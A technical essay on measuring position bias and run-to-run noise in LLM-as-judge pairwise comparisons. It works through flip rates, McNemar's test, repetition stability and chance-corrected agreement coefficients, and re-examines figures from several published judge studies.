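The limit also partly explains one of the study's findings. Shi and colleagues conclude that more consistent judges are generally fairer, from a plot of PC against PF that is shaped like an arrow pointing right. The plot narrows partly because a judge with a PC of 0.9 can't have a PF beyond ±0.1, while one with a PC of 0.3 can be anywhere up to ±0.7. PF / (1 − PC), which equals irr − ipr, would be more informative because it measures how evenly a judge's flips divide. Claude-3.5-Sonnet's flips on DevBench were very one-sided (0.22 / 0.24 = 0.92), although its PC of 0.76 was respectable.

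### Could the lean be due to chance?

Even a judge with no lean will rarely split its flips exactly in half. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired verdicts, asks how surprising the split would be if each flip were equally likely to go either way. The statistic is

(pcn − rcn)² / (pcn + rcn)

For the first example, the statistic is 16² / 40 = 6.4. Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level, and 6.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011. An exact calculation based on coin tosses gives about 0.017, which is safer when there are few flips. So a judge with no lean would produce a split at least this uneven less than 2% of the time. A 20/20 split gives a statistic of 0, and a 40/0 split gives 40.

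In Zheng and colleagues' default test, GPT-4 favoured the first slot in 24 of the 80 pairs and the second in 4, so the statistic is 20² / 28 = 14.3. This is strong evidence that GPT-4 leans towards the first slot, even though the test was fairly small.

McNemar's test ignores stable pairs, so 28 flips in one direction and 12 in the other give a statistic of 6.4 whether the set has 200 pairs or 20,000. In the larger set, PF would be −0.0008, which is too small to matter for most purposes. The test is used to judge whether a lean is likely to be real, and PF measures its size.

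*The Coin Flip Judge?* uses a related method called a sign test, which counts questions instead of flips. For GPT-4o-mini, the first answer won the majority of verdicts on 21 of 29 questions (p = 0.024). For GPT-4.1-mini, it did so on 17 of 29 (p = 0.458). The paper counted ties as wins for the second answer, so the first answer should win fewer than half the questions if the judge has no lean. This makes GPT-4o-mini's result somewhat stronger than its p-value suggests. A sign test on all questions includes those where one answer is clearly better, so even a perfect judge would fail it if the better answers happened to come first more often. McNemar's test drops such questions because their verdicts don't flip.

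### Published leans that exceed the limit

Norman and colleagues measure what they call position bias as |P(A wins) − 0.5|, the distance between the first-slot share and one half, over MT-Bench pairs shown in both orders. Without ties, this can't be more than half the flip rate. For the 17 judges with both figures on MT-Bench, the numbers are:

| Judge | Position bias | Half the flip rate | Flip rate |
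|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.0945 | 0.189 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.0610 | 0.122 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 0.0440 | 0.088 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.0570 | 0.114 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.0385 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.053 | 0.0390 | 0.078 |
| GLM-5 | 0.052 | 0.0480 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 0.0635 | 0.127 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 0.0615 | 0.123 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.0175 | 0.035 |
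| GPT-oss 120B | 0.037 | 0.0260 | 0.052 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 0.0905 | 0.181 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.015 | 0.0205 | 0.041 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 0.0685 | 0.137 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 0.0370 | 0.074 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 0.0475 | 0.095 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.0190 | 0.038 |

Nine of the 17 judges have a lean larger than half their flip rate, and four of them (Qwen 3 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) have a lean larger than the whole flip rate. The paper doesn't discuss this mismatch, and I can't identify the cause from what it reports.

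Ties are one possible explanation for Qwen 3 8B's 0.192. MT-Bench verdicts can be A, B or a tie, and if ties count in the total, a judge that declares many of them has a low first-slot share without leaning either way. Qwen 3 8B would have to declare a tie in about 38% of its verdicts to produce 0.192 this way, which seems high. It agreed with people on 81% of the items where they chose a winner, so it called at most 19% of those items ties. Norman and colleagues describe the human labels as balanced between A, B and tie, so the judge would also have to declare a tie on more than three-quarters of the items that people called ties. If ties are left out of the total, even more would be needed, over half of all verdicts.

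The position-bias figures and the flip rates come from different runs, which could also explain a small difference between them. But Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts whenever it repeated a comparison, so a new run seems unlikely to have doubled its lean.

The published figure could also be the first slot's share of wins minus the second slot's, instead of the distance from one half. Every figure would then be twice as large, and the limit would be the whole flip rate. Thirteen judges would be within that limit, and the other four would exceed it by only 0.003 to 0.006, which could be due to separate runs. This formula fits the numbers best but contradicts the paper's definition. "A" might also refer to a particular answer instead of the slot, in which case the figure would partly reflect which system wrote better answers. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict with its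 answer order, which would settle the question.

Position bias distinguishes judges that flip about equally often, such as Minimax M2.7 (0.020) and Qwen 3 8B (0.192). Norman and colleagues had predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, which can reason step by step, would all score below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but the study had switched off or restricted the three models' reasoning. The formula takes an absolute value, so the table doesn't show which slot any of these judges favours.

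### The lean depends on the task, the format and the language

It would be convenient if each judge had a fixed lean that a researcher could measure once and correct for. Shi and colleagues found that the direction can change even for the same judge. Seven of the 22 judges in their tables have a PF with opposite signs on MT-Bench and DevBench:

| Judge | PF, MT-Bench | PF, DevBench |
|---|---|---|
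| Gemini-1.0-pro | +0.30 | −0.05 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | +0.06 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4 | +0.02 | −0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.01 | +0.11 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −0.02 | +0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.03 | +0.25 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | −0.07 | +0.40 |

Some of these changes are smaller than they sound. GPT-4's score of +0.02 on MT-Bench is close to no lean, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's two scores are both small. The change for Gemma-3n-E4B is much larger. Claude-3.5-Sonnet's score stayed positive but rose from +0.01 to +0.22. The difference in tasks may not fully explain the changes, because the study allowed ties on only one of the two benchmarks.

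Each of these scores is an average over many tasks and systems, so leans in opposite directions can cancel out. Qwen2.5-72B averaged −0.01 on MT-Bench, but with a standard deviation of 0.16. It could still lean towards the first or second answer on a particular kind of question.

Shi and colleagues also used a regression to predict PF from the judge, the task, the gap in quality between the answers, and their length. Across both benchmarks, the judge explained about five times as much variation as the task. The regression may understate how much the task matters, because it modelled each task as having the same effect on every judge. If a task pushed one judge towards the first answer and another towards the second, that would mostly count as unexplained variation.

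The format of the verdict can matter as much as the task. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 was consistent on 93.4% of pairs when it named the better answer, but on 61.5% when it gave a single rating, with low numbers for the first answer and high numbers for the second. More than 78% of the inconsistent cases involved a 5, the rating for a strong preference for the second answer. That implies a PF of at least about +0.2, compared with −0.25 for GPT-4 in Zheng and colleagues' test. Under the same rating format, Qwen, an earlier model from the same family as Qwen 3 8B, preferred the second answer in over 90% of cases and was consistent on only 8% of pairs.

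In PRIMEAPE, Mikhailov and colleagues had twelve judges compare answers in seven languages, with each pair shown in both orders. The judges favoured the answer shown first, but the effect varied between languages and criteria, so a correction based on English answers might not work for Hindi or Yoruba.

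## How much of the change would happen if nothing were altered?

Judges vary between runs on identical input, so some verdicts that change after a swap would have changed anyway. To find out how many, a researcher has to repeat the comparison without swapping the answers.

The repeat flip rate is how often two runs on identical input give different verdicts. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers three times each, always in the same order. It gives the same verdict all three times on 88 pairs and splits two to one on the other 12. There are three ways to choose two of the three runs, and in a two-to-one split, two of those three choices give different verdicts. The repeat flip rate is therefore 12 × (2/3) / 100, or 8%.

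### Other measures of the same instability

Shi and colleagues measure repetition stability (RS). For each query, they find the judge's most common verdict and take the share of trials that returned it, then average over all queries:

RS = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxₖ |Cₖʲ| / nⱼ

N is the number of queries, nⱼ is the number of trials on query j, and |Cₖʲ| is the number of those trials in which the judge chose option k. In the example, 88 pairs score 1 and 12 pairs score 2/3, so RS is 0.96.

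With three trials and two possible verdicts, the repeat flip rate is 2 × (1 − RS), because a two-to-one split lowers a pair's RS by one-third and raises its flip rate by two-thirds. An RS of 0.96 means a flip rate of 8%, and an RS of 0.85 means 30%. If the judge may declare a tie, the formula is only approximate, because it gives too high a rate when three trials produce three different verdicts. With more than three trials, it gives an upper limit.

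Norman and colleagues use two measures. Self-consistency, which is the same as repetition stability, is how often individual runs match the judge's majority verdict. Test-retest reliability is the judge's agreement with itself across independent runs. The paper defines test-retest reliability as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, but the published figures look like the uncorrected share of pairs of runs that agree. Minimax M2.7, which judged each item three times, is 0.057 below a perfect score on self-consistency and 0.112 below on test-retest reliability. Uncorrected agreement would give this ratio of about one to two, whereas alpha would be at least 0.17 below a perfect score. The other nine judges with three runs show about the same ratio, so one minus the test-retest figure is a good estimate of the repeat flip rate.

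### How many items waver, and how much

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) splits the repeat flip rate into two factors. The waver fraction is the share of items on which the judge changed its verdict at least once, and the conditional intensity is the average repeat flip rate on those items. In the example, the waver fraction is 12% and the conditional intensity is 67%, which multiply to give a repeat flip rate of 8%.

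The waver fraction grows with the number of runs because each extra run is another chance for a rare verdict to appear. Take an item on which the judge picks X 95% of the time. The chance that R runs all agree is 0.95ᴿ + 0.05ᴿ, which shrinks as R grows. If every item in a set were like this one, the measures would be:

| Runs per item | Waver fraction | Conditional intensity | Repeat flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
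| 2 | 9.5% | 100% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 42% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 24% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 10% | 9.5% |

The judge is equally unstable in every row, but only the repeat flip rate stays the same, so it is the measure to use when comparing studies with different numbers of runs. Ayyagari also warns that the two factors are comparable only when the number of runs is equal.

### Separating noise from order

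Suppose a judge that can't declare a tie compares two answers, X and Y. It picks X with probability p when X is first and q when X is second, and each run is independent.

- Two runs with X first disagree with probability 2p(1 − p).
- Two runs with X second disagree with probability 2q(1 − q).
- One run in each order disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

The average of the first two is p + q − p² − q², and the third is p + q − 2pq. Subtracting the average from the third leaves p² − 2pq + q², which is (p − q)². Averaged over all pairs of answers, this becomes:

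Expected swap flip rate − average repeat flip rate of the two orders = mean of (p − q)²

Suppose a judge picks answer X with probability p = 0.6 in one order and q = 0.4 in the other. The swap flip rate is 0.36 + 0.16 = 52%. The repeat flip rate is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% in either order, so noise alone would account for 48 of the 52 points. Swapping the order adds only 4 points, although it turns X from the usual winner into the usual loser.

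Small order effects are hard to see because the swap flip rate rises with the square of the shift in the judge's chance of picking X. A shift of 10 points adds one point to the rate, while a shift of 50 points adds 25. If the judge may declare a tie, the difference between the swap flip rate and the repeat flip rate is half the sum of the squared shifts in the probabilities of X, Y and a tie.

In the first 200-pair example, the swap flip rate was 20%. Suppose the researcher reruns both orders, and 18 verdicts change in the original order and 14 in the swapped one. The repeat flip rates are 9% and 7%, averaging 8%, which leaves 12 points attributable to the order. Those 12 points could mean that the order completely reversed the judge on 24 pairs and had no effect on the others, or that it partly shifted the judge on more pairs.

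With little data, the estimated difference can be negative. In the earlier example of a pair judged ten times in each order, X won nine of the original runs and eight of the swapped runs, so 26% of the combinations across orders disagreed. Within the original order, 9 of the 45 pairs of runs disagreed (20%), and within the swapped order, 16 of 45 did (36%). These average 28%, two points above the 26% across orders. The true difference is a mean of squares and can't be negative, so the negative estimate only shows that twenty runs on one pair are too few to detect an order effect.

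Noise can raise the flip rate, but it doesn't bias the flips toward either slot. A judge picks the first slot both times with probability p(1 − q) and the second slot both times with probability q(1 − p). The difference is p − q, and preference fairness (PF) estimates its average with the sign reversed. If the order has no effect, p = q and the two kinds of flip are equally likely, so McNemar's test from the previous section works however noisy the judge is.

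PF also sets a minimum for the order's contribution, because the mean of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of the mean. For a PF of −0.08, that minimum is only 0.0064, or about two-thirds of a percentage point. A judge can therefore have a real lean even if its swap flip rate is barely above its repeat flip rate.

### Does a repetition stability of 0.85 rule out noise?

Shi and colleagues tested whether position bias was just random variation by running each query three times at temperature 1. They sampled three questions per task and four of the competing systems. They report that capable judges generally scored above 0.85 on repetition stability, and conclude that these judges' position bias is not due to chance.

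A judge that decides by coin toss has an expected RS of 0.75, so an RS of 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds. Over three runs, the coin-tossing judge has a 25% chance of giving the same verdict each time and otherwise splits two to one, so its expected RS is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (2/3) = 0.75. A judge with an RS of 0.85 has a repeat flip rate of about 30%, which would give it a position consistency (PC) of 0.70 even if the order had no effect. Nine of the 15 judges in the main comparison had a PC of 0.70 or more on MT-Bench.

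A fairer test compares each judge's repeat flip rate with its swap flip rate. These are five of the judges on MT-Bench:

| Judge | RS | PC | Repeat flip rate, 2 × (1 − RS) | Swap flip rate, 1 − PC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0% | 24% | 24 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | 8% | 20% | 12 points |
| o1-mini | 0.90 | 0.76 | 20% | 24% | 4 points |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 26% | 28% | 2 points |
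| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.89 | 0.79 | 22% | 21% | −1 point |

The claim holds for GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. The other three models also have an RS above 0.85, but noise could explain most or all of their flips. GPT-4o and o1-mini have the same position consistency, but o1-mini would probably have changed most of its flipped verdicts even without a swap.

The RS a judge needs depends on its position consistency (PC), so no single threshold works for every judge. Noise can explain all the flips if 2 × (1 − RS) is at least 1 − PC, so RS has to exceed (1 + PC) / 2 to rule this out. The threshold is 0.88 for a PC of 0.76 and 0.91 for a PC of 0.82. Claude-3-Haiku had a PC of only 0.23 on DevBench, so its threshold was about 0.62, well below its RS of 0.90.

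These differences are rough because Shi and colleagues measured RS on a small sample and PC on the whole benchmark. On DevBench, Gemini-1.5-pro's estimated repeat flip rate was 26% but its swap flip rate was 16%, which can't be true of the same queries. The judge also failed to return a readable verdict 13% of the time on DevBench, which may have lowered its RS.

### Judges at temperature zero

Developers often reduce noise by setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always chooses the most likely next word. Many also pin the judge, which means fixing the exact model version. Ayyagari tested whether these two measures make verdicts repeatable.

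The study used four judges on Google's cloud platform and ran every comparison ten times with identical input. Ten models had each answered 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of real user requests, and the judges compared each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. This made 5,000 comparisons per run, and a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, added 8,050. The study applied the strict tie rule.

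| Judge | Repeat flip rate, Arena-Hard | Waver fraction, Arena-Hard | Conditional intensity, Arena-Hard | Repeat flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.4% | 34.0% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 9.0% | 39.8% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 12.5% | 39.6% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 13.7% | 37.8% | 9.71% |

The waver fraction for each Claude model is its repeat flip rate divided by its conditional intensity. The judges differ greatly in the share of items on which they waver, but their flip rates on those items are similar. With ten runs, an item with one dissenting verdict has a repeat flip rate of 20%, and an item split five to five has a rate of 56%. If every split from 1–9 to 9–1 were equally common, the average would be 40.7%, which is close to the judges' conditional intensities.

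Ayyagari didn't isolate the cause of the remaining noise but lists three likely sources from earlier work. Rounding errors can depend on how many requests a chip processes together. Some models route a request through different internal components depending on what else is running. Providers also spread requests over different hardware.

Claude Haiku 4.5's figure may be too low. The study didn't prevent the provider from returning stored answers to repeated requests, which would hide noise, so Ayyagari treats all the rates as lower bounds. Norman and colleagues disabled this caching, and their test-retest figure of 0.935 for the same model on MT-Bench implies a repeat flip rate of about 6.5%. The two studies used different questions and answers, so caching may not explain the whole gap.

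### Equal noise in both orders doesn't rule out a position effect

In a small swap test before the main study, Ayyagari had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro compare answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite on 80 prompts, ten times in each order. Claude Haiku 4.5's repeat flip rate was 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates were 6.2% and 7.6%. Ayyagari treats the similar rates as evidence against position bias for this pair of models.

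A judge can have the same repeat flip rate in both orders yet prefer X in one and Y in the other. If it picks X with probability p, two runs in the same order disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 0.48 whether p is 0.6 or 0.4. In the extreme case, a judge that always picks the first answer has a repeat flip rate of 0% in both orders and a swap flip rate of 100%.

The paper's better argument is that the same model won overall in all ten runs, regardless of the order. This rules out a position effect large enough to reverse the overall result, but not a smaller one. In the first 200-pair example, system X won in both orders even though a fifth of the verdicts flipped. Ayyagari acknowledges that the quality gap between Flash and Flash-Lite could have hidden a position effect on closer pairs.

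The pilot data could answer this question for these 80 prompts. Pairing each run in one order with each run in the other would give up to 100 pairs per prompt, and the share of pairs that disagree could be compared with the repeat flip rates. The paper doesn't report this share, and it can't be calculated from the main study because the GPT-4 answer always came first.

### The Coin Flip Judge study

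In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared an answer from GPT-4o-mini with one from GPT-4o on 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. The paper chose pairs in which both answers were good, so its noise levels are probably higher than on a typical benchmark.

The mean flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The medians were only 4% and 6% because a minority of questions accounted for most of the flips. Each judge had eight questions with a flip rate above 20%. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten.

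One reasoning question reached a flip rate of 56% with GPT-4.1-mini, which seems worse than a coin toss. The explanation is in the definition, which is one minus the share of trials that returned the most common verdict:

Flip rate = 1 − max(n_A, n_B, n_tie) / N

With two possible verdicts, the most common one always has at least half the trials, so the share of trials that differ from it can't exceed 50%. Allowing ties adds a third verdict, so the most common one can have as little as a third of the trials, which raises the limit to 67%. If 56% of trials differ, the most common verdict came up in 22 of the 50 trials and the other two shared the remaining 28.

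This definition also makes the judges look steadier than the repeat flip rate does. The two judges' 13.6% average is the chance that one run differs from the judge's usual verdict, but the paper describes it as the chance that a verdict changes on a re-run. If a judge departs from its usual verdict in 20% of runs on a question, with no ties, two runs disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. The paper's averages for its 14 steadier and 15 less steady questions imply an overall repeat flip rate between 14% and 23%.

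Some of the measured noise may also come from the order of the answers, which the study randomised. If the verdicts record which answer won, about half the pairs of runs compare the same order and half compare opposite orders. The disagreement between runs then includes half of the order effect, or (p − q)² / 2, where p and q are the chances that a given answer wins in each order. For p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, the disagreement rate would be 50%, between the repeat flip rate of 48% and the swap flip rate of 52%. The paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for GPT-4o-mini's answer, so it isn't clear whether the verdicts record the winning answer or the winning position. If they record the position, a judge that always preferred the same answer would appear to flip about half the time.

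Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the mean flip rate over ten trials per question to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on seven of the 29 questions, and on one of them its verdicts were evenly split.

Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict also helps, but the benefit of each extra trial shrinks quickly. At temperature 1, a single trial matched the majority of 50 trials 86.6% of the time. Three trials were enough for 90% agreement, and 11 for 95%. On the less steady questions, reaching 90% took 15 trials. Voting only removes noise within the mix of answer orders the researcher uses, so the majority of 50 runs in one order can still be the opposite of the majority of 50 runs in the other.

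### A steady judge with a strong lean

Qwen 3 8B, the highly repeatable but strongly biased judge in Norman and colleagues' study, is the clearest case of an order effect with almost no noise. On MT-Bench, its test-retest reliability of 0.992 was the highest of the 17 judges, and its self-consistency was 0.995. Other judges had very different combinations of noise and order effect:

| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Implied repeat flip rate | Swap flip rate | Difference |
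|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.8% | 18.9% | 18.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 1.2% | 12.2% | 11.0 points |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 11.2% | 18.1% | 6.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.917 | 8.3% | 9.5% | 1.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.946 | 5.4% | 4.1% | −1.3 points |

Qwen 3 8B and Minimax M2.7 have similar swap flip rates, but noise could explain more than half of Minimax M2.7's and almost none of Qwen 3 8B's. Qwen 3 8B is so repeatable that p and q must be close to 0 or 1 on nearly every pair, so (p − q)² is close to 0 or 1 too. The order of the answers must therefore have decided Qwen 3 8B's winner outright on about 18% of pairs.

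The negative difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a reason to be careful with the smaller figures. One possible cause is that Norman and colleagues compared the majority verdicts of the two orders, which would remove some noise from the swap flip rate before the subtraction. The difference would then understate the effect of order for the noisier judges but hardly change for Qwen 3 8B, which has little noise.

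Norman and colleagues call the combination of high test-retest reliability and strong position bias the "consistency-bias paradox". Their other example is Gemini 2.5 Flash. When a judge's test-retest figure is above 0.95, they recommend checking for position bias before calling the judge reliable.

Setting the temperature to 0 can make an order effect more visible. For example, a judge that answers with a single letter might, at temperature 1, pick X with probability 0.6 in one order and 0.4 in the other. At temperature 0, it would always pick X in the first order and Y in the second, because those are its more likely answers. Its repeat flip rate would fall from 48% to 0%, while its swap flip rate would rise from 52% to 100%. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8 instead, the judge would always pick X at temperature 0, and its swap flip rate would fall from 26% to 0%. The effect is less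 predictable for judges that write out their reasoning first, because choosing the most likely next word at each step doesn't always lead to the most likely verdict.

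## When does agreement need correcting for chance?

A low flip rate doesn't show that a judge's verdicts depend on what the answers say. Suppose a judge favours system X's formatting and picks X on 95% of pairs in each order, whatever the answers contain, with the exceptions falling at random. Its relabelled verdicts match on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the pairs, so its swap flip rate is 9.5%, close to the 9.9% average for the 17 judges that Norman and colleagues ran on MT-Bench.

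Chance-corrected coefficients subtract the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. Statisticians disagree about how to estimate this chance agreement, and the choice of method matters most when nearly all the verdicts are the same.

### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa (κ) in 1960:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the observed agreement, which in a swap test is the position consistency (PC). pₑ is the agreement expected by chance: multiply each label's share in one run by its share in the other, then add the products. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* describes the result as the excess over chance agreement divided by the largest excess possible. A κ of 1 means that the verdicts always match, 0 means that they match as often as chance would produce, and a negative value means that they match less often.

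In the balanced 200-pair table, where X won 90 pairs in both orders and Y won 70, X took 59% of the verdicts in the original order and 51% in the swapped order:

- pₑ = 0.59 × 0.51 + 0.41 × 0.49 = 0.502
- κ = (0.80 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.60

In the lopsided table, where X won 150 pairs in both orders and Y won only 10, X took 89% and 81% of the verdicts:

- pₑ = 0.89 × 0.81 + 0.11 × 0.19 = 0.742
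- κ = (0.80 − 0.742) / (1 − 0.742) = 0.23

The judge flipped on 20% of pairs in both tables, but chance alone would produce 74% agreement in the lopsided one, which leaves the judge little room to do better than chance.

Kappa needs relabelled verdicts. Raw slot letters from the balanced table would give a κ of −0.59.

### What lowers kappa and what raises it

For two labels, κ depends on three quantities. f is the flip rate, PF is preference fairness, and S is the number of stable wins for X minus the number for Y, divided by the number of pairs:

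κ = (1 − 2f − S² + PF²) / (1 − S² + PF²)

This formula rearranges a result that Byrt, Bishop and Carlin published in 1993. They called S the prevalence index. Their bias index is the difference between X's shares in the two runs, which equals −PF if X came first in every original run. Both tables have f = 0.20 and PF = −0.08, but S is 0.10 in the balanced table and 0.70 in the lopsided one. In the lopsided table, S² subtracts 0.49 from both the numerator and the denominator, so κ is 0.23, compared with 0.60 in the balanced table.

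Oddly, a stronger lean towards one slot also makes κ higher. Feinstein and Cicchetti described both effects in 1990, and *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* credits them with the discovery. Their paradoxes are that κ can be low despite high agreement when both raters favour the same label, and that κ is higher when the raters' label shares differ than when they are lopsided in the same way.

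The second paradox is a problem for swap tests. If a judge always picks the first slot and X comes first in all 200 original runs, the judge picks X 200 times, then Y 200 times after the swap. Its verdict flips on every pair, so observed agreement is 0. Chance agreement is also 0, which makes κ 0, the same as for a judge that tosses a coin. If the order in the original runs were randomised, the same judge would have a κ of −1. Randomising is therefore better if κ is the measure.

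### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, which for a swap without ties is the flip rate. Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, which is the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from the pooled verdicts of both orders differ. The balanced table has 220 verdicts for X and 180 for Y, so Dₑ is 0.496 and α is 1 − 0.200 / 0.496 = 0.60. The lopsided table has 340 and 60, so Dₑ is 0.256 and α is 0.22.

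α pools the verdicts from both orders, so a preference for one slot doesn't raise it. A judge that always picks the first slot has an α of about −1, however the researcher ordered the answers in the original run.

A difference between κ and α can reveal that a judge favors one answer position. When Norman and colleagues compared each judge's letters with the answer key on JudgeBench, κ and α were within 0.01 of each other for every judge except Qwen 3 8B, which had a κ of 0.289 and an α of 0.257. Given its 64.5% agreement with the key, this gap implies that the judge's share of "A" verdicts differed from the key's by about 20 percentage points. That fits the strong position bias they found for this judge on MT-Bench.

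Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability*, notes that the coefficient also works with any number of observers, ordered and numeric scales as well as plain categories, missing data, and small samples. A researcher who runs each order five times and gets a few unreadable verdicts can compute a single α from all the runs, whereas Cohen's kappa compares two complete sets of verdicts.

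An ordered scale can also treat a change between a tie and a win as a partial disagreement. In the earlier example with ties, 50 of 200 verdicts changed, and 22 of those were full reversals. If every change counts equally, α is 0.59. It rises to 0.65 if a tie sits halfway between the two wins and disagreements are weighted by squared distance, which makes a reversal count four times as much as a change between a tie and a win.

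### Gwet's AC1 and the adjusted kappa

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, objects that κ estimates chance agreement as though every verdict might have been a guess. Gwet instead assumes that raters guess on only some items and classify the rest with certainty, so only the guesses can produce chance agreement.

Nobody can see which ratings were guesses, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the labels are spread. With two labels, let p be the average share of one label over both runs. The estimated share of guesses is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when the labels are split evenly and 0 when every rating is the same. A guess matches the other rating half the time, so:

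- pₑ = ½ × 4p(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p)
- AC1 = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

For the balanced table, p is 0.55, pₑ is 0.495 and AC1 is 0.60. For the lopsided table, p is 0.85, pₑ is 0.255 and AC1 is 0.73.

With two labels, AC1's chance agreement equals α's chance disagreement, apart from a small correction for sample size. So as one answer wins more often, α deducts more for chance and AC1 deducts less.

The prevalence-adjusted kappa sets chance agreement at one half regardless of the label shares, so the formula reduces to 2pₒ − 1, or one minus twice the flip rate. It is 0.60 for both tables. With two labels, it is identical to Holley and Guilford's G-index, which Gwet discusses, and to Bennett's S, which Xie (2013) uses as a reference in arguing that AC1 is a better choice than κ. In a swap test without ties, the adjusted kappa gives the same information as the flip rate.

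The last two columns of this table show the extremes:

| Measure | Balanced table | Lopsided table | Always picks the first slot | Picks X 95% of the time at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 20% | 20% | 100% | 9.5% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's α | 0.60 | 0.22 | about −1 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.73 | −1 | 0.90 |
| Adjusted κ | 0.60 | 0.60 | −1 | 0.81 |

### One table, two very different judges

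The last column is the best argument for κ and α. The judge in it ignores the answers, and AC1 gives it 0.90.

Gwet's simulations favour AC1. With 95% of items in one category and each rater guessing on 5% of items, κ came out 32% to 39% below the true reliability, while AC1 was within 1% of it. However, the simulations assumed that guesses were fair coin tosses and that all other ratings were correct. A judge whose guesses nearly always land on X breaks the first assumption.

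The argument on the other side concerns a good judge on an uneven set. Suppose a judge picks the better answer 95% of the time, and its mistakes in the two orders are independent. Its verdicts match on 90.5% of pairs no matter how often X is the better answer. As Gwet's algebra shows, κ still depends on that share:

| Share of pairs where X is better | Agreement | Cohen's κ | AC1 | Adjusted κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
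| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 80% | 90.5% | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 90.5% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

When X is better on every pair, this careful judge picks X 95% of the time in each order, with random exceptions. The judge that ignored the answers did the same. Their contingency tables are identical, so no coefficient calculated from them can distinguish the two judges. Distinguishing them requires different data, such as pairs in which Y is known to be better. The careful judge would pick Y on most of those pairs, while the other would keep picking X.

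For a swap test, the right coefficient depends on what the researcher wants to know:

- **How often does the verdict survive the swap?** The flip rate is enough. The adjusted kappa is the same number on a scale where a coin toss scores 0.
- **Do the two orders agree on which pairs X wins and which pairs Y wins?** κ and α measure this, after allowing for the agreement that the win totals alone would produce. α is safer if the judge may lean towards a slot.
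- **How much agreement is left after removing guesses?** AC1 estimates this if the judge's guesses are close to coin tosses.

Correcting for chance is most useful for comparing judges that chose from different numbers of options. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had four models assign blame in everyday conflicts posted on Reddit, using five possible verdicts. When they changed only the layout of the prompt, such as whether the verdict came before or after the explanation, the verdicts agreed 67.6% of the time and κ was 0.55. With two options chosen equally often, the same 67.6% would give a κ of only 0.35, because verdicts would agree 50% of the time by chance.

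### Which answer is called X?

In the lopsided table, X is always the same system. Many benchmarks instead pair answers from dozens of systems, where "X" means whichever answer the file lists first.

Suppose the researcher tosses a coin for each of the 200 lopsided pairs to decide which answer to call X. On average, the 160 stable pairs would split into 80 for X and 80 for Y, and the 40 flips into 20 in each direction. κ would then rise from 0.23 to 0.60, although no verdict has changed. If the names are arbitrary, a low κ may only reflect the order of the answers in the file, and shuffling the names turns κ into the adjusted kappa. If X is always the same system, the names should stay fixed, because shuffling them would also hide any tendency of the judge to favour that system regardless of quality.

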